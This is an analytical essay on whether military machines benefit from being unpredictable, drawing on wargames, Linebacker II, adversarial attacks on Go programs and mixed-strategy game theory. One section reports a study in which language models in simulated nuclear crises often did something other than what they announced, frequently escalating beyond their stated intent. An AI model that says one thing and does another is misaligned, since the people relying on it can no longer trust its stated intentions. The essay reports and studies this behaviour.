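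A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that unpredictability loses its coercive force once others come to expect it, citing Donald Trump's pressure on Iran and his threats over Greenland. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) also doubt that his second administration's "strategic uncertainty" will produce better deals. But the political scientist Andrew Latham thinks the United States' ambiguity about whether it would fight for Taiwan still works, because it doesn't lock either side into automatic escalation. This ambiguity is narrower because China is uncertain about one American decision, while the issue in dispute and the action that might trigger a response are fairly clear.

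An autonomous weapon would avoid one of the madman's difficulties because it might really be unable to weigh the consequences of a war, whereas Khrushchev had to pretend. But the weapon's owner would still have to make the danger known, which Nixon failed to do, and convince the rival that complying would end it. Both are probably harder with a machine, because a rival can't question it at a summit and the owner's next software update could undo any assurance about how it will behave.

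### Moving forces without notice

The United States tried a much milder form of unpredictability in 2018. That year's National Defense Strategy introduced dynamic force employment, which meant moving forces in peacetime on less regular schedules. The defense secretary, James Mattis, wanted them to be "strategically predictable for our allies and operationally unpredictable for any adversary". The policy was meant to keep adversaries from knowing where American forces would go next without making allies doubt that those forces would support them.

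The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts came home in July 2018 after only three months at sea. *What to Expect When You Don't Want Your Adversaries to Know* (Meyerle and MacSleyne, 2021) describes a homecoming without a band or balloons. A few days earlier, Admiral Christopher Grady had suggested that the ships could leave again at any time. Under the same policy of unpredictable deployments, carriers sailed to the High North and fighter jets flew to Japan for exercises at short notice.

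Meyerle and MacSleyne, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, credit the policy with making forces more flexible and giving them practice working with allies in unfamiliar places. They also call it "light on analytic rigor" and consider its long-term benefits unclear. Sudden deployments disrupted family life and complicated maintenance. Confrontation with Iran in 2019 and 2020 then required long deployments to the Middle East, which left few carriers free for surprise deployments. The carrier Nimitz spent a record ten months at sea.

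The two halves of the slogan proved hard to separate. Some European allies complained that the maneuvers in the High North sent mixed messages about the American presence. An ally that can't tell where the carriers will be next month may doubt that they will come when needed. Meyerle and MacSleyne also warn that Russian or Chinese forces could mistake a sudden arrival for the start of an attack and act first. They cite no case of this happening, nor any in which a surprise deployment deterred a rival. They recommend keeping the vast majority of deployments steady and predictable.

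This policy kept a timetable secret, but American commanders always knew where their ships were going. It therefore provides little evidence about machines that their owners can't fully control. It does suggest that secrecy can unsettle allies even when commanders control their forces. Uncrewed vessels would spare sailors the disruption, but allies and rivals would still have to work out why the vessels had suddenly appeared.

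### Not knowing how far a rival relies on AI

The 2023 CSIS simulations came closer to testing uncertainty about machines. CSIS recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to advise a fictional nuclear power, Green State. Its rival, Purple State, had a territorial dispute with Green's ally, Orange State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group learned how far Purple had adopted AI. Purple followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did.

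In the first round, players chose three responses from 24 options, ranging from diplomacy to military pressure. The group that knew about Purple's AI and the group that didn't showed no statistically significant difference in strategy or in the average forcefulness of their choices. Both usually combined several kinds of pressure and looked for ways to calm the crisis. But mid-level measures made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices, compared with 36% of the informed group's, and the uninformed group chose the mildest measures 4 times, compared with 10. CSIS interprets this as probing by players who wanted to find out what Purple could do.

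Purple then attacked Orange with cruise missiles and killed four Green military advisers. The groups still did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to hit, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, Purple struck Green's airfields, early-warning radars and satellites. This time the uninformed group chose a significantly stronger conventional response. Its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping a strong strike would make up for what they didn't know. The informed group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

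If uncertainty deterred people by itself, the uninformed players should have been more cautious. They showed no clear sign of this early on, and later they responded with more force. But 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and the study made several comparisons, which raises the odds that its one significant difference in military response arose by chance. The players' uncertainty also concerned how Purple used AI across its whole national security apparatus, so a captain facing a single unpredictable vessel might react differently.

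### Models that announce one thing and do another

AI systems can also replace the human players in such games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, such studies typically used single decisions or simplified payoffs. They could therefore reveal little about whether a model's actions match its stated intentions over a long crisis.

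Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games, totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model declared an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Its opponent could compare the two only afterwards. Declared actions matched actual ones about 70% of the time on average. The rate was 72–75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini.

Claude's results changed greatly as the stakes rose, which its average does not show. In the table, "low" actions go no further than nuclear posturing, and all "high" actions are above the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons.

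| Level of Claude's action | Did what it announced | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

An opponent that trusted Claude because of its record in minor confrontations would have been wrong far more often once the stakes rose. Claude departed from its signal in 16% of low-level actions, but in 73% of middle-level and 60% of high-level ones. Grouping the results by the severity of Claude's actions exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a harsh action is more likely than a mild one to exceed what Claude had announced. Even so, opponents could see the record of earlier turns and failed to adjust.

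Gemini relied most on seeming unpredictable. It described this as a strategy in 29% of its turns and won 4 of its 12 games against the other models. Claude did so in 14% of its turns and won 8 games, while GPT-5.2 never did and won 6. This is weak evidence against the madman strategy, since each model played only 12 such games. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini did not come up with the role on its own. Payne found that opponents struggled to predict Gemini and that its behavior created distrust.

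In the games, whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the software also had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the model whose action was replaced was told about the accident. This resembles Schelling's mechanism, except that the opponent saw only a larger attack and could not tell that chance had caused it, so the element of chance could not work as a threat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, accidental and deliberate combined.

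GPT-5.2's record is the best argument for some unpredictability. In games without a deadline, it reliably announced restraint and then showed it. Opponents learned that they could safely push further, and it lost all four of these games against other models. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, because the prospect of certain defeat made it far more aggressive. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, it chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional mobilization, citing GPT-5.2's history of doing less than it announced. The surprise made the attack more effective, but Gemini had no reason to back down beforehand because it did not expect the attack.

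## How do opponents exploit a machine they can predict?

A rival captain who can predict what a patrol vessel will do has much of the information needed to plan how to beat it. To exploit a machine, an opponent watches or provokes it, works out the rule behind its reactions, and then chooses what game theorists call the best reply, the action that does best against that rule.

How much the opponent gains depends on the machine's rule. Suppose a vessel can guard only one of two channels each night, and a smuggler gets through by using the other. If the vessel chooses by tossing a coin, half of all attempts succeed, whatever the smuggler does. If it guards the northern channel nine nights out of ten, a smuggler who has noticed will always go south and succeed 90% of the time. A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent can get by playing the best reply to it than by playing the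 best reply to the best possible strategy. Here it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and it rises to 0.5 if the vessel always guards the north.

### Provoking a reaction

Watching a machine takes little effort, but it only shows how the machine reacts to whatever happens to come along. A captain who wants to know how a vessel responds to a fast approach can send a speedboat at it. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Thomas Shugart uses the term "stimulative intelligence" for what a rival learns by forcing a reaction and recording it. The rival learns about the vessel's programming if it is autonomous, or about the operator's training and doctrine if a person is steering it remotely.

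An opponent can find a fixed rule quickly. Suppose an autonomous vessel sounds an alarm whenever a boat comes within a certain distance, and the boat's captain knows only that the distance is below 1,000 meters. An approach to 500 meters rules out half the range, and each further approach can halve what remains. After five approaches, the captain knows the distance to within about 31 meters, since 1,000/2⁵ ≈ 31. A human crew would be harder to measure, because different officers react differently and might become suspicious after the third odd approach. If a whole fleet runs the same software, the captain can also test five vessels once each, so that none records a pattern. A navy can limit what such tests reveal by reserving some behavior for wartime.

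Armed forces exploited fixed reactions long before they had autonomous vessels. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* (1987) describes an American gunship crew in Vietnam who knew that the SA-7 missile steered toward heat. When one rose out of the trees in 1972, a crewman fired a flare pistol out of the rear door, and the missile followed the flare.

Opponents can also exploit people with drilled reactions. North Vietnamese missile radars gave off a telltale signal just before a launch, and the American aircrews who hunted them watched for it. The missile crews learned to send the signal without launching. Similarly, the Americans could often make a battery switch off its radar just by starting the launch sequence for a radar-seeking missile.

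### Eleven nights over Hanoi

In December 1972, President Nixon launched Linebacker II, sending B-52 bombers against Hanoi and the port of Haiphong to force North Vietnam back to peace talks. Strategic Air Command controlled the bombers from its headquarters in Omaha and chose the targets and the routes near them. For the first three nights, it sent the bombers along the same line from the northwest, at the same altitudes and times. The figures below come from Drenkowski and Grau's *Patterns and Predictability*, which compares American records with those of Soviet advisers in Hanoi.

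| Night beginning | B-52s sent | Shot down | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 18 | 129 | 3 | Single line to Hanoi |
| December 19 | 93 | 0 | Same |
| December 20 | 72 | 6 | Same |
| December 21 | 30 | 2 | Same approach, new way out |
| December 22 | 30 | 0 | Haiphong instead of Hanoi |
| December 23 | 30 | 0 | Lightly defended area, varied altitudes |
| December 24 | 30 | 0 | Railroads outside Hanoi's defenses |
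| December 26 | 120 | 2 | Hanoi and two other cities, many routes at once |
| December 27 | 60 | 2 | Hanoi area, many headings and altitudes |
| December 28 | 60 | 0 | Hanoi |
| December 29 | 60 | 0 | Targets away from Hanoi |

According to Teixeira's *Linebacker II* (1990), the defenders often let the first group of bombers pass and used it to learn the route and turning points that later groups would repeat. North Vietnamese fighters flew near the bombers to report their altitude and speed, and missile crews then fired salvos at the groups that followed. The crews could launch missiles without guidance to where they expected the bombers to be, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *B-52s and Linebacker II*.

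The bombers were most vulnerable just after dropping their bombs, when the plan required a sharp turn. The turn pointed their radar jammers away from the defenses and changed a tailwind of more than 120 knots into a headwind, which HistoryNet calculates cut their ground speed by nearly 250 knots. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s in the war, believes the turn was left over from nuclear bombing, where crews had to escape the blast, and that nobody had dared to remove it.

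The crews saw the danger and criticized the tactics after the first night. But Strategic Air Command had to finish its planning 42 hours before takeoff, and the second night's crews were already heading to their aircraft when the first night's crews finished reporting. When one captain asked who was planning such stupid tactics, the briefers replied that the common routes were "for ease of planning". On the second night, the defenders fired about 200 missiles without bringing down a bomber. Partly for that reason, the commander kept the plan for a third night, when the defenders shot down six. An owner whose machines survive a few encounters could easily make the same mistake, because the opponent may still be learning.

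After Christmas, Strategic Air Command handed most of the planning to the Eighth Air Force in Guam. On December 26, 120 bombers attacked from several directions within 15 minutes. The defenders had shot down 11 bombers in 324 flights (3.4%) through December 21, compared with 4 in 300 flights (1.3%) from December 26 on.

The new routes don't fully explain the fall in the loss rate. Teixeira reports that the planners also doubled the number of supporting aircraft and began attacking missile storage sites, and that the defenders were running short of missiles by the end. Four of the six bombers lost on December 20 lacked updated jamming equipment. The total losses are also disputed. The Air Force counted 15, North Vietnam claimed 34, and Drenkowski and Grau put the figure between 22 and 27. The account of gunners letting the first bombers pass is therefore better evidence that the defenders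 exploited the bombers' predictability than the fall in the loss rate is. Anatoliy Khyupenen, the Soviet general who directed the advisers, also wrote that American aviation used "four templates" and that this helped the defenders detect the aircraft in time and fight them.

The bombers had human crews, but central planning and strict discipline had made these hundreds of people about as predictable as a computer program. The crews could see the missiles coming. But the bombers in a group protected one another with their jammers, so one wing commander threatened to consider a court-martial for any aircraft commander who broke formation to dodge a missile.

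### Beating a champion without playing well

Opponents can exploit a machine even if it never repeats a route and plays far better than any human. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built an attacker to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

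KataGo learned by playing against itself, but the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to forecast KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo on any position, but the attacker had no access to the numbers inside the network.

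The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end games too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

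The attacker played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it, but people could copy its trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players used the trick against several other leading programs.

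KataGo's developer explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research. Such rings seldom arise when the program plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from. They also come in a huge number of variations, and learning to handle one does not teach the program to handle the rest.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's own remedy, which added examples of the attack to its training. The second trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a different type of neural network. The first two defenses stopped the original attacker almost completely, and the new program lost only 2.5% of its games to it. None of the three stopped attackers that trained against the defended program. Even when the programs examined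 tens of thousands of positions before each move, these attackers won 56% of games against the first defense, 42% against the second and 78% against the third.

More recent work on other games supports this. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a card game were closely matched against each other but finished 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them. The experiment trained only one such learner per agent, so the exact gap may not be reliable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an attacker remove some of a player's options, much as a navy might block a channel. Choosing which options to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a small poker game, and 4.8 times as much in a larger one. The victims did not recover with further training.

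KataGo's developers gave opponents a copy of their software to practice against, which a navy would not do. But its rivals might capture a copy, since Iran and China have both lifted American drones out of the water. They could also train against a similar program and hope the same attack works. In Go, the automated attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two programs it had never trained on, but people who understood the attack did much better. War also offers far fewer chances to practice than Go, and an opponent at sea never has a complete view of the situation.

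### Somersaults and a cardboard box

A group of US Marines exploited a machine without using any computing power. Paul Scharre tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing a system to detect people as part of a program called Squad X. According to Business Insider, the developers trained the system for six days with a team of Marines. The Marines then devised a game to test it. Eight of them put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

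WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) reports that Marines easily outwitted an AI system designed to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two others hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, they had worked out that they could get past the detector by not looking human.

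This anecdote concerns one prototype with a week's training and has no comparison group. Today's image models have learned from far more pictures and might well detect a box with legs. But the Marines' method doesn't depend on the box. They had spent six days watching what the system learned, which gave them a good idea of what was missing from its training. They also needed to understand how the machine differed from a person, because any human sentry would have noticed a giggling box.

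### Pushing past a cautious machine

Opponents can exploit a machine without fooling it if they know it will always give way. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball uses game theory to analyze a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crosswalk. Each does better by going first, but both lose if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually hesitate in front of human drivers, who might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. Millard-Ball's model suggests that because self-driving cars will be cautious, pedestrians will be able to step out in front of them with impunity.

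Suppose a pedestrian assigns a value of 1 to crossing first and -10,000 to being hit. Stepping out makes sense only if the chance that the car won't stop is below 1 in 10,000. Few people would trust a human driver that far, but they might trust a self-driving car with a long record of stopping. The safer the car, the more often people will make it wait. Millard-Ball suggests that these delays to passengers could slow the adoption of self-driving cars in cities.

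In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited this caution by placing traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis, which made the taxis stop until someone removed the cones. They spread the method online, and it worked on both Waymo and Cruise taxis. The episode shows that people will exploit a cautious machine when they have a motive, but not how often ordinary pedestrians do so.

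A patrol vessel that always gives way has the same problem. A few fishing boats could crowd it out of its patrol area one turn at a time, without touching it or breaking a law. Its owner could program it to hold its course more often, but then it would sometimes collide with a boat whose crew had made an honest mistake.

### Just below the line

Rivals who know a machine's firing rule also know what they can do safely. If an armed vessel fires on any boat that comes within 500 meters, a rival's boat can stay just outside that range all day, blocking the vessel's view and jamming its radio.

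Hiding the firing distance would keep the rival farther away. Suppose the rival gains 1 for every 100 meters it closes and loses 20 if the vessel fires. The rival knows only that the firing distance is between 300 and 700 meters, all equally likely. Moving from 700 to 600 meters would gain it 1, but the 25% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 5, so it stops at 700. However, a fishing crew wouldn't know the distance either and might wander in to 600 meters and come under fire.

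Rivals can also repeat a small action, such as a close approach, many times. A vessel that assesses each approach separately will respond to the twentieth as it did to the first, even if the first nineteen have already driven it from its station. A human commander would probably notice the pattern and decide it had gone on long enough. Programmers can make the vessel track repeated approaches, but the rival can then look for the new threshold.

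Real forces often confront each other while staying below a line. In March 2023, a Russian military aircraft harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed. When Indian and Chinese troops clashed in 2020 on their disputed border, where agreements restricted forces and weapons, they fought with fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but CNAS suggests that the agreements may have kept the death toll lower by keeping firearms out of the fight. Pushing a rival below the line can therefore be useful if what happens there is less dangerous than what would happen above it.

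### One weakness in every copy

The bombers over Hanoi show that predictable behavior was a problem long before autonomous weapons. Software makes the problem worse because every copy reacts the same way. Human captains trained at the same academy still differ in temperament and experience, so a trick that fools one may fail on another.

If an opponent's trick has a 10% chance of working on any given software design, and each vessel in a fleet of 20 has its own design, the trick would defeat two vessels on average. The chance of losing all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. If all 20 vessels share one design, the average loss is still two, but there is a 10% chance of losing the whole fleet.

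The rival also learns more from each success when the vessels are identical. A trick that beats one of 20 copies will probably work on the other 19 in similar conditions, whereas the rival would learn little about the rest from beating one of 20 different designs. With copies, the rival could try the trick once in a remote place, then use it everywhere on the same morning.

Buying several designs would help only if their weaknesses differed. The ring trick worked against Go programs from several teams. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the common cause was the type of neural network most of these programs used, but their own program, which used a different type, had the same weakness. They now think the likely cause is training by self-play. Two navies that buy from different companies could end up with the same flaw if the companies train their systems in similar ways.

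### How quickly can the owner respond?

Software has a clear advantage over human habits because its owner can change every copy at once. The B-52 crews complained on the first night, but tactics did not fully change until eight days later. A navy with a tested update could in principle send it to the whole fleet overnight, and everything the rival had learned about the old version might become useless.

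Go suggests that an owner who knows about a trick can train a machine to resist it, but that the opponent may then find another. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that showed the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version that was looking ahead. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that version, using a slightly different ring. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them.

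Military updates are usually slower than this. The navy has to check that the new version hasn't introduced a worse fault, and in wartime it may have no link to a vessel at sea. In 1987, American aircraft identified enemy radars by comparing their signals with a stored list, and the work of changing that list had to be sent back to the United States. The delay could be critical, so the Air Force was developing a way to change the list in the field.

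The owner also has to notice the problem. KataGo's estimates gave little warning that it was about to lose, and a vessel that fails to detect an intruder won't record one. A rival that finds a weakness in peacetime has good reason not to use it, since using it even once might prompt the owner to fix it. *With Waveforms and Wits* makes this point about electronic warfare, where forces often hide their best tricks until they can surprise an enemy at a decisive moment. A year without incidents could mean that a vessel has no serious weakness, or that a rival has found one and is saving it for a war.

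## How does random behavior help in combat, and what does it cost?

If a machine picks its next move at random, even an opponent who has watched it for a year can guess wrong. How much this helps depends on the probability the owner assigns to each move, and game theory shows how to choose those probabilities.

The calculation is simplest for a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. A drone trying to get past an air defense battery is close to zero-sum, since either the drone survives or the battery destroys it. A crisis is not, because both governments lose if a war starts by accident. The benefits calculated here therefore apply to fighting, not to a standoff in which a captain is still deciding whether to shoot.

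### Choosing between two routes

Suppose a drone can take route A or route B, and the defender has one battery, which can guard only one of them. Route A crosses open country, so it is fairly safe without the battery and nearly hopeless with it. Route B runs through hills, which are more dangerous to fly through but give some cover. The drone's chances of survival are:

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
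|---|---|---|
| Drone takes A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Drone takes B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A defender that knows the drone's plan, perhaps from long observation, will guard whichever option the drone always takes. The drone then survives 10% of the time if that option is A and 30% of the time if it is B.

The owner could instead toss a fair coin before each flight. If the defender guards A, the drone survives with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. If the defender guards B, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. A defender who knows about the coin will guard A, so the coin raises the probability of survival only from 0.30 to 0.35.

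A mixed strategy can use any odds, not just even ones. If p is the probability of taking route A, the drone's chance of survival is

0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p if the defender guards A

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p if the defender guards B

The defender will pick whichever gives the lower number. Taking A more often hurts the drone if the defender guards A and helps it if the defender guards B, so the drone's worst case is best where the two are equal:

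0.6 − 0.5p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so p = 0.3

The drone should take route A 30% of the time and route B 70% of the time. It then survives with probability 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, whichever route the defender guards. On average, 45 out of 100 flights get through instead of 30, with the same hardware.

The defender can do a similar calculation. If it guards A with probability q, the drone survives with probability 0.8 − 0.7q on route A and 0.3 + 0.3q on route B. Both equal 0.45 at q = 0.5, so the defender can hold the drone to 0.45 by tossing a fair coin. This matches the minimum the drone can guarantee itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the two guarantees are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, calls this number the value of the game and argues that sophisticated players should average about that much over many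 rounds.

Always taking B falls short of this value by 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, which is its exploitability. The fair coin's exploitability is still 0.10. An owner who got the odds backwards and took A 70% of the time would survive only 25% of the time. In this example, any plan that takes A more than 60% of the time does worse than always taking B.

Small errors in estimating the four survival figures matter much less. If the owner thinks an unguarded route A gives 0.8 when it really gives 0.5, the 30% plan yields 0.36 against a well-informed defender, while the best possible plan yields about 0.39.

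An owner who uses the best mix also misses the chance to exploit a weak opponent. If the defender guards B every night out of habit, a drone that always takes A survives 80% of the time, while one that follows the mix survives only 45%. But an owner who switches to A every night becomes predictable too, and a defender who notices can cut survival to 10%.

### How programs learn to mix

Real problems have too many options to solve by hand, so researchers have trained programs to find good odds by playing against themselves. Self-play doesn't always find them. Suppose two programs play the route game and each always switches to the best reply to the other's last move. The drone takes B, so the defender guards B. The drone moves to A, the defender follows, and the drone goes back to B. The programs repeat this cycle and never settle on 30 and 70.

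Poker programs got around this by keeping a running total of regret, meaning how much better each rejected action would have done, and choosing actions with high regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program's average odds over many rounds approach the best mix, even though its choices keep swinging. In 2019 a program called Pluribus used a method of this kind to beat professionals at six-player poker, where the minimax theorem does not apply. Its calculations led it to bluff by sometimes betting big with weak hands, because a player who bets big only with strong hands shows everyone else when to fold.

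Stratego is a harder test and looks more like war. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on a popular online games site, but the best humans remained stronger.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, passed that level with a program called Ataraxos. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

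Sokota and colleagues prevented the circular chase by penalizing the program for moving too far from random play and for changing its strategy too much at once. As training went on, they reduced the first penalty and made each change of strategy smaller. If they reduced the first penalty too slowly, the program stayed weak. If they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its choices lost most of their randomness, which often made it easy to exploit. The program also played worse when they replaced its learned starting arrangements with purely random ones, so, as with the coin toss, randomness helped only when the program had learned which options to choose more often.

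Other programs have recently surpassed the best humans at games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman player of fog-of-war chess, in which players cannot see most of the enemy's pieces. Obscuro runs on consumer hardware. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play an online strategy game. The program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

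Those scores include many losses for a superhuman player. Sokota and colleagues point out that playing Stratego well requires so much randomization that competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. A good mixed strategy keeps an opponent from finding a reliable way to win, but the opponent still sometimes wins by luck.

None of these results shows that the programs are safe from a determined attacker. Niemeijer played only 20 games, whereas the program that beat KataGo at Go practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo for a vast number of games. An attacker trained the same way might find a weakness in Ataraxos too. The programs also learned in simulators that follow the rules of the game exactly, and Ataraxos played 163 million training games this way. No navy can simulate a rival's defenses that accurately.

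### Spreading forces over several battlefields

A commander can also choose at random where to send forces. In the game Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and the larger force wins each battlefield. If each has six units to divide among three battlefields, any fixed division will lose to an opponent who knows it in advance. The opponent can abandon the most heavily defended battlefield and outnumber the other side by one unit on each of the other two. For example, 0-3-3 beats 2-2-2 on two of the three battlefields.

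People who play this game for money learn to randomize. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, players with fewer resources randomly gave up some battlefields and concentrated on the others. Players with more resources defended every battlefield but varied how much they committed to each. When a larger force only improved the odds of winning a battlefield instead of guaranteeing it, both sides simply divided their resources among the battlefields. Outnumbering an opponent by one unit is worth much less under that rule, so there is less reason to hide where that unit will be.

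DARPA has promoted mosaic warfare, in which a military fights with many small units that it can combine in different ways, instead of a few large and expensive ones. In the RAND study *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) used Blotto to examine when this would help.

Suppose two commanders fight over three battlefields. One has six small units and the other has two large ones, each worth three small ones. Their total strength is equal, but the small units can be divided among the battlefields in 28 ways and the large ones in only 6. The commander with small units can send four to a battlefield chosen at random and one to each of the others. If the opponent sends the large units to separate battlefields, the four small units have a two-thirds chance of facing one of them. When they do, they win there, and a single small unit wins the battlefield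 the opponent left empty. If the opponent sends both large units to one battlefield, the small units win the other two. So the commander with small units wins most of the battlefields at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the opponent does.

Grana and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as forces grow, because a force with enough large units can also be divided in many ways. The advantage persisted at every force size when the units had several different capabilities and the battlefields responded differently to each. It also remained when units broke down at random, and the mosaic side could tolerate a higher failure rate when forces were small. An earlier RAND working paper, *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2020), likewise found that dividing a force into smaller pieces generally helps most when resources are scarce and the enemy fights in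 large blocks.

These results come from an abstract game, which assumes that units reach their battlefields at no cost and do exactly what the plan requires. Grana and colleagues recommend adding details such as realistic targets and limited supplies of missiles before drawing firmer conclusions.

### Missiles that turn late in flight

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence from combat. The American-made Patriot, Ukraine's main defense against ballistic missiles, has to predict where a missile will be so that an interceptor can meet it there. In May 2025 Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, said that Russian missiles were maneuvering in flight, which made this prediction harder.

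TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency similarly attributed Ukraine's inconsistent results with the Patriot to Russian improvements, including missiles that could change trajectory. Ukraine shot down only 1 of 7 ballistic missiles on June 28, 2025, and stopped 7 of 13 on July 9.

That October, the Financial Times reported that Russian missiles were veering off course or diving steeply near their targets, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025). Firstpost, citing the same investigation, reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August to 6% in September, although Russia launched fewer of them.

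The longer record supports maneuvering less clearly than this steep fall seems to. In the table below, the figures through October 2025 come from *Iskander*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, those for December from Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*, and those for 2026 from NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

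| Period | Ballistic missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June–September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| October 1–24, 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| December 2025 | 57 | about 14 | about 25% |
| September–November 2026, including hypersonic missiles | about 331 (estimate) | 26 | about 8% |

The sources do not all count the same types of missile, so small differences mean little. But the rate more than doubled in the summer of 2025, after Ihnat had described the maneuvers, so maneuvering can't be the only thing affecting it.

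The monthly interception figures probably depend a great deal on where Russia aimed. RUSI counted six Patriot batteries in Ukraine, and most other Ukrainian defenses can't stop these missiles. From June to September, Ukraine made 67 interceptions, 52 of them in six attacks, and it intercepted none in 36 of the 50 attacks. A few strikes on well-defended or undefended places can therefore change a monthly figure substantially. Even so, RUSI found a downward trend in places known to have a Patriot.

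RUSI weighed three explanations for the decline without choosing one. Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path, which makes them faster and lets them turn harder. This is plausible, though one type of Patriot interceptor was designed to hit even faster targets. Russia may also be using better decoys, which would fit reports that it had updated the missiles' software, but RUSI found no concrete evidence of them. RUSI thought larger or better-coordinated attacks were an unlikely cause, because Ukraine seemed to do better against ballistic missiles when Russia fired more at once.

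By 2026 a shortage of interceptors had become the most obvious explanation. The US Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) reported that Ukraine stopped about 88% of Russian drones and missiles in the first three months of the year, up from about 81% in the previous quarter. Ballistic missiles were much harder to stop. On the night of January 12, Ukraine downed just 2 of 18, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's missile interception rate slides lower* (2026). The inspector general's report on the following quarter (2026) described significant shortages of munitions against ballistic missiles. In August, Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) also cited the missiles' speed, the small number of air defense batteries, and Russia's practice of mixing the missiles with drones and decoys.

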